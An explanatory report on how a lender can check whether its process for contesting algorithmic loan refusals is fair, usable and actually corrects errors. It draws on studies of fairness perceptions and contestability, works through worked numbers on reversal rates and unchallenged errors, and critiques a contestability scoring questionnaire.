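A reviewer who sees the algorithm's answer first may also judge less well. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with the help of an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, people who saw it before judging were less accurate than people who judged first. When it was right, seeing it beforehand improved accuracy in the first experiment but showed no significant benefit in the larger second one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing ways of combining people and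 algorithms, and these experiments did not test appeals. Still, the results suggest a simple precaution. The analyst could read the corrected file and the applicant's documents and write down a provisional view before looking at the estimate.

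## Checking whether a challenge process works

To find out whether its written procedure works, the lender has to check whether applicants consider it fair, whether they can use it and whether it corrects wrong refusals. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others, since people may approve of an appeal process they have never tried, and an appeal that is easy to file may still go to a reviewer who rejects every appeal.

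### Whether people find the process fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested what makes a loan decision seem fair. Their 267 online participants each read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan a bank had rejected. The researchers varied four features of the story, which gave 24 versions:

| Feature | Versions |
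|---|---|
| Explanation | None, or the weight of each piece of information and the changes that would have led to approval |
| Human oversight | None, or a bank employee who checks decisions when the algorithm's confidence is low |
| Right to contest | None, or Kim can object and add information for the same system to reconsider, or a new person decides again on the same information |
| Purpose of the loan | A home or a holiday |

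Participants then rated the fairness of the information Kim received, of the bank's procedure and of the process overall. Explanations raised the ratings of the information and accounted for 22% of their variation, after allowing for the other features. A right to contest raised the ratings of the procedure and accounted for 14% of their variation, after the same allowance. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness more strongly (coefficient 0.87) than ratings of the information did (0.27).

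This suggests that a lender cannot make up for a missing appeal with a better explanation. But participants doubted that either kind of appeal gave Kim much power. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average ratings were:

| | No right to contest | Add information | New decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim has a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim can influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

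The right to contest had its largest effect on answers to whether Kim could have the decision corrected, but that question nearly repeated what participants had just read. In their comments, 47 participants said they wanted applicants to be able to discuss or negotiate the decision with a person. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that a dialogue might work better than a plain appeal, though they did not test a dialogue.

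Human oversight did not make decisions seem fairer in the loan experiment, but human intervention did in a later study in Yurrita Semperena's dissertation, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025). The employee in the loan experiment checked only the cases where the algorithm was unsure, so participants may still have thought of the decision as the algorithm's.

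The experiment has a more serious limit for a lender that wants to evaluate its own process. Participants read that Kim could appeal, but never saw the result of an appeal. A bank whose reviewers rejected every appeal could have received the same ratings. Participants were also judging a stranger's refusal, and people tend to rate a process as fairer when it gives them what they want. The lender should therefore survey real applicants after the ruling on their appeal, and separately report the answers of those who lost. It should ask applicants whether the reviewer dealt with their evidence as well as whether the process felt fair.

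### Whether people can use it

Many people will contest a decision with someone's help, so the helper also has to be able to use the process. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for social counsellors whose clients are affected by a welfare fraud detection system. Working with counsellors in a three-stage project, they analysed what information the counsellors needed, turned those needs into requirements, and designed and evaluated a rough version of the interface, then a detailed one.

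The counsellors wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel when reading them. Explanations helped them find reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with the client, and a conversational format let them ask their own questions. Schmude and colleagues found that human intervention was still crucial, because a challenge involves the counsellor, the client and the agency. These findings are a good guide to designing an interface, but they do not establish whether clients with such an interface challenge more decisions or win more often.

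In another of her studies, Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, and again found that their ability to contest a decision depended on front-line officials and third parties. A lender that tests only its website would miss the effect of its own front-line staff and of third parties.

The process must also accept the challenges people want to bring. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. The factors in the decision or their weights came up in 28 answers, and the use of artificial intelligence in 10. A form that accepts only factual corrections would exclude both objections.

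Asking people whether they understood a letter is a weak test of whether they can act on it. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, describes an earlier study in which 30 people in Vienna learned about an algorithm that predicts whether job-seekers will find work. The study treated understanding as the ability to use knowledge flexibly. Some who received extra information as written text forgot it or could not apply it, and participants welcomed the chance to talk it through.

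The lender could run a similar test with its own letters. It would give volunteers the invented applicant's refusal letter and file, with proof of the €4,000 repayment and the employer's letter among several irrelevant papers. Because the lender planted the error, it knows what a successful challenge requires and can count how many volunteers notice the wrong debt, find the right form and send both documents. Half of the volunteers could work with a debt adviser, to show how much difference help makes.

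But volunteers have little to lose, and Harvard CRCS reports that fear kept some applicants who had been refused housing from acting on an explanation. So the lender should also record how many real applicants start a challenge, finish it and receive a ruling, and compare the figures for people with and without a helper. It should then call some of those who never started and ask why.

If these changes succeed, the lender will receive more challenges. Schmude warns that this can overload an institution, so the lender should watch waiting times and add reviewers before cases pile up. In the experiment with Kim, 47 participants mentioned speed as an advantage of a process without human involvement, and a slow review would remove that advantage.

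### Whether it corrects errors

Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applications in a year and 600 of these refusals are wrong. "Wrong" here means that a careful review of the true facts under the lender's norms would reverse the refusal. The challenges turn out as follows:

| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Challenged | 60 | 240 | 300 |
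| Overturned | 54 | 24 | 78 |
| Still in place | 546 | 9,376 | 9,922 |

The reversal rate is 78 out of 300, or 26%, and reviewers rule correctly on 270 of the 300 challenges, or 90%. Despite these seemingly good figures, 546 of the 600 wrong refusals stand. Reviewers wrongly rejected challenges to six of them, and the other 540 were never challenged. Reviewers also reversed 24 correct refusals, so the total number of wrong decisions falls only from 600 to 570.

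The share of wrong refusals that the process corrects depends on two rates:

share corrected = share of wrongly refused people who challenge × share of those who win

If 10% of the people a lender wrongly refuses challenge the decision, and its reviewers correct 90% of the refusals challenged, the process corrects 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%, of all wrongful refusals. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 10%. Doubling the share of wrongly refused people who challenge would raise it to 18% with the same reviewers. The lender would therefore correct far more wrongful refusals by reaching applicants than by training its reviewers.

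The reversal rate is also weak evidence of how well the reviewers judge challenges. If they had overturned 78 of the 300 challenged refusals at random, the rate would still be 26%, but they would have corrected only about 16 wrong refusals. Their 90% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a reviewer who rejected every challenge would be right 80% of the time.

A lender's reversal rate can fall when its decisions improve. Suppose the lender starts asking about parental leave before it decides, which halves the number of wrong refusals to 300. If nothing else changes, 30 wrongly refused people challenge and 27 of them win. Adding the same 24 mistaken reversals as before gives 51 reversals out of 270 challenges, so the rate falls to 19%. A regulator that treated a high reversal rate as a sign of a good process would rate this lender lower than before, even though it now makes fewer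 wrong refusals.

### Finding the errors nobody challenged

A real lender would not know that 600 refusals were wrong, but it could estimate the number by reviewing a random sample of the 9,700 unchallenged refusals as if the applicants had challenged them. It would have to contact those applicants and ask for their evidence, because the files alone would not show who took parental leave.

The reviewers' own mistakes would distort the result. In the example, they overturn 90% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the correct ones. In a sample of 500, they would overturn about 72, or 14.5%, although only 5.6% of the unchallenged refusals are wrong. The lender can correct for this if it knows both rates:

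share wrong = (0.145 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.056

That gives about 540 wrong refusals among the 9,700. With a sample of 500, chance alone could move the estimate anywhere between roughly 2% and 9%, so the lender would need a larger sample or a second reviewer to get a more reliable estimate. The lender could measure the two rates by mixing in test files with known answers, such as files with a planted debt error.

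Reviewing the sample would still miss some bad decisions. Reviewers can find wrong facts and misapplied norms, but not every wrong prediction, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If the norms treat parental leave as unemployment, reviewers who follow them will find nothing wrong with refusals made on that basis. The outside body should therefore check the standard the reviewers apply, and preferably some of the sampled cases too.

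Published figures on public benefits and credit need the same care. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that government agencies around the world have wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud by using detection algorithms, and that some of these people went bankrupt or lost their jobs. We can't tell from that total how many of them challenged the accusation in time, or how many of the challenges succeeded. Nor can we tell from court victories such as those in *Beyond Explanation*, because few wrong decisions reach a court.

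*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a paper on lending, observes that regulators increasingly rely on a "human in the loop" although there is little empirical understanding of how this works. A lender could help by publishing its numbers of refusals, challenges and reversals, along with an estimate of how many wrong refusals nobody challenged. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether a lender with a 26% reversal rate is doing good work or has left 546 mistakes uncorrected.

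### The Contestability Assessment Score

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a way to score a system from 0 to 1, based on a review of 92 papers. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about eight properties, and each property p has a weight λₚ:

CAS = Σ λₚ × (score for p ÷ maximum score for p)

They apply the score to an example of a bank with an opaque lending model:

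| Property | What earns full marks | Weight | Bank's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A model that is understandable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | The people affected can contest, not just experts | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | Detailed logs that the bank keeps for long enough and shares | 0.12 | 7 of 10 | 0.084 |
| Built-in safeguards | Any safeguard against harmful behaviour | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
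| Adaptivity | Regular retraining or data updates in response to feedback | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | 0.000 |
| Auditing | An independent external audit | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | Ten features, such as free challenges and clear timelines | 0.07 | 3 of 10 | 0.021 |
| Explanation quality | Top ratings from users on ten statements | 0.07 | 20 of 50 | 0.028 |

The contributions add up to 0.513, although Moreira and colleagues give the total as 0.44. They say the changes they consider highly feasible would raise it to 0.62, but the contributions they list for that version add up to 0.801. Part of this increase comes from giving the bank full marks for explainability once it offers what-if scenarios. The questionnaire allows full marks only for a model that is understandable by design, and the bank's model would still be opaque.

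Other scores depend on how the assessor reads the question. The paper first defines safeguards as protection against retaliation or harm during a challenge, but the question is about mechanisms that prevent harmful decisions. The bank gets full marks even though it offers no guarantee against retaliation. It also loses half the marks for openness because only applicants can bring a challenge, though the questionnaire allows full marks when end users can contest. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the assessments are subjective, so two assessors could easily give the same bank different totals.

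A system can get a high score even if nobody can challenge its decisions. A system with an understandable model, excellent explanations, complete logs, safeguards and an external audit, but no way to contest a decision, scores zero for openness, adaptivity and ease of contestation. It still gets 0.71 overall, well above the bank's score, because the formula adds the properties together and good explanations can make up for a missing appeal. A lender that uses the score should treat openness as a condition that a system must meet before it gets any points for the other properties.

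A high score also doesn't prove that challenges correct mistakes. A lender with an opaque model can reach 0.85 if it earns full marks on everything else, and the questionnaire doesn't measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers reverse. The formal definition of contestability in the same paper includes the success rate of the group whose challenges succeed least often, but the questionnaire leaves this out. An organisation earns one of the ten points for ease of contestation by letting people see statistics on past challenges, which adds 0.007 to its total whether those statistics are good or bad.

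The questionnaire is more useful as a list of things to fix than as a measure of success. The bank could see from its low marks that it offers challenges only in English and does not learn from the challenges it receives. Even the success rate in the formal definition would need careful interpretation, since a reviewer who approved every challenge would have a perfect rate.

### A checklist for the loan procedure

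The lender can use these checks before it introduces the procedure and again each year, once it has real cases to examine:

| Matter | What to check | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | An applicant or her chosen helper can bring a challenge | Debt advisers give up because they cannot get access to their clients' files |
| Parties | The reviewer can approve a loan against the model's result | Every reversal follows a rerun of the model, and none rests on the reviewer's own judgment |
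| Knowledge | The applicant sees her file and the reasons for the refusal | In tests, most volunteers miss a planted error in the debt figure |
| Knowledge | The lender keeps the inputs and the version of the model it used | Rerunning the original file does not return the original estimate |
| Dialogue | The applicant can raise facts for which the model has no field | Reviewers record parental leave as unemployment |
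| Dialogue | The lender gives all its reasons at once and answers her evidence | A new reason appears after she has answered the old ones |
| Outcomes | A successful challenge changes both the record and the decision on time | The €9,000 returns to her file, or the lender accepts her evidence and never decides again |
| Outcomes | The lender looks for wrong refusals that nobody challenged | Applicants keep winning on the same ground, one at a time |
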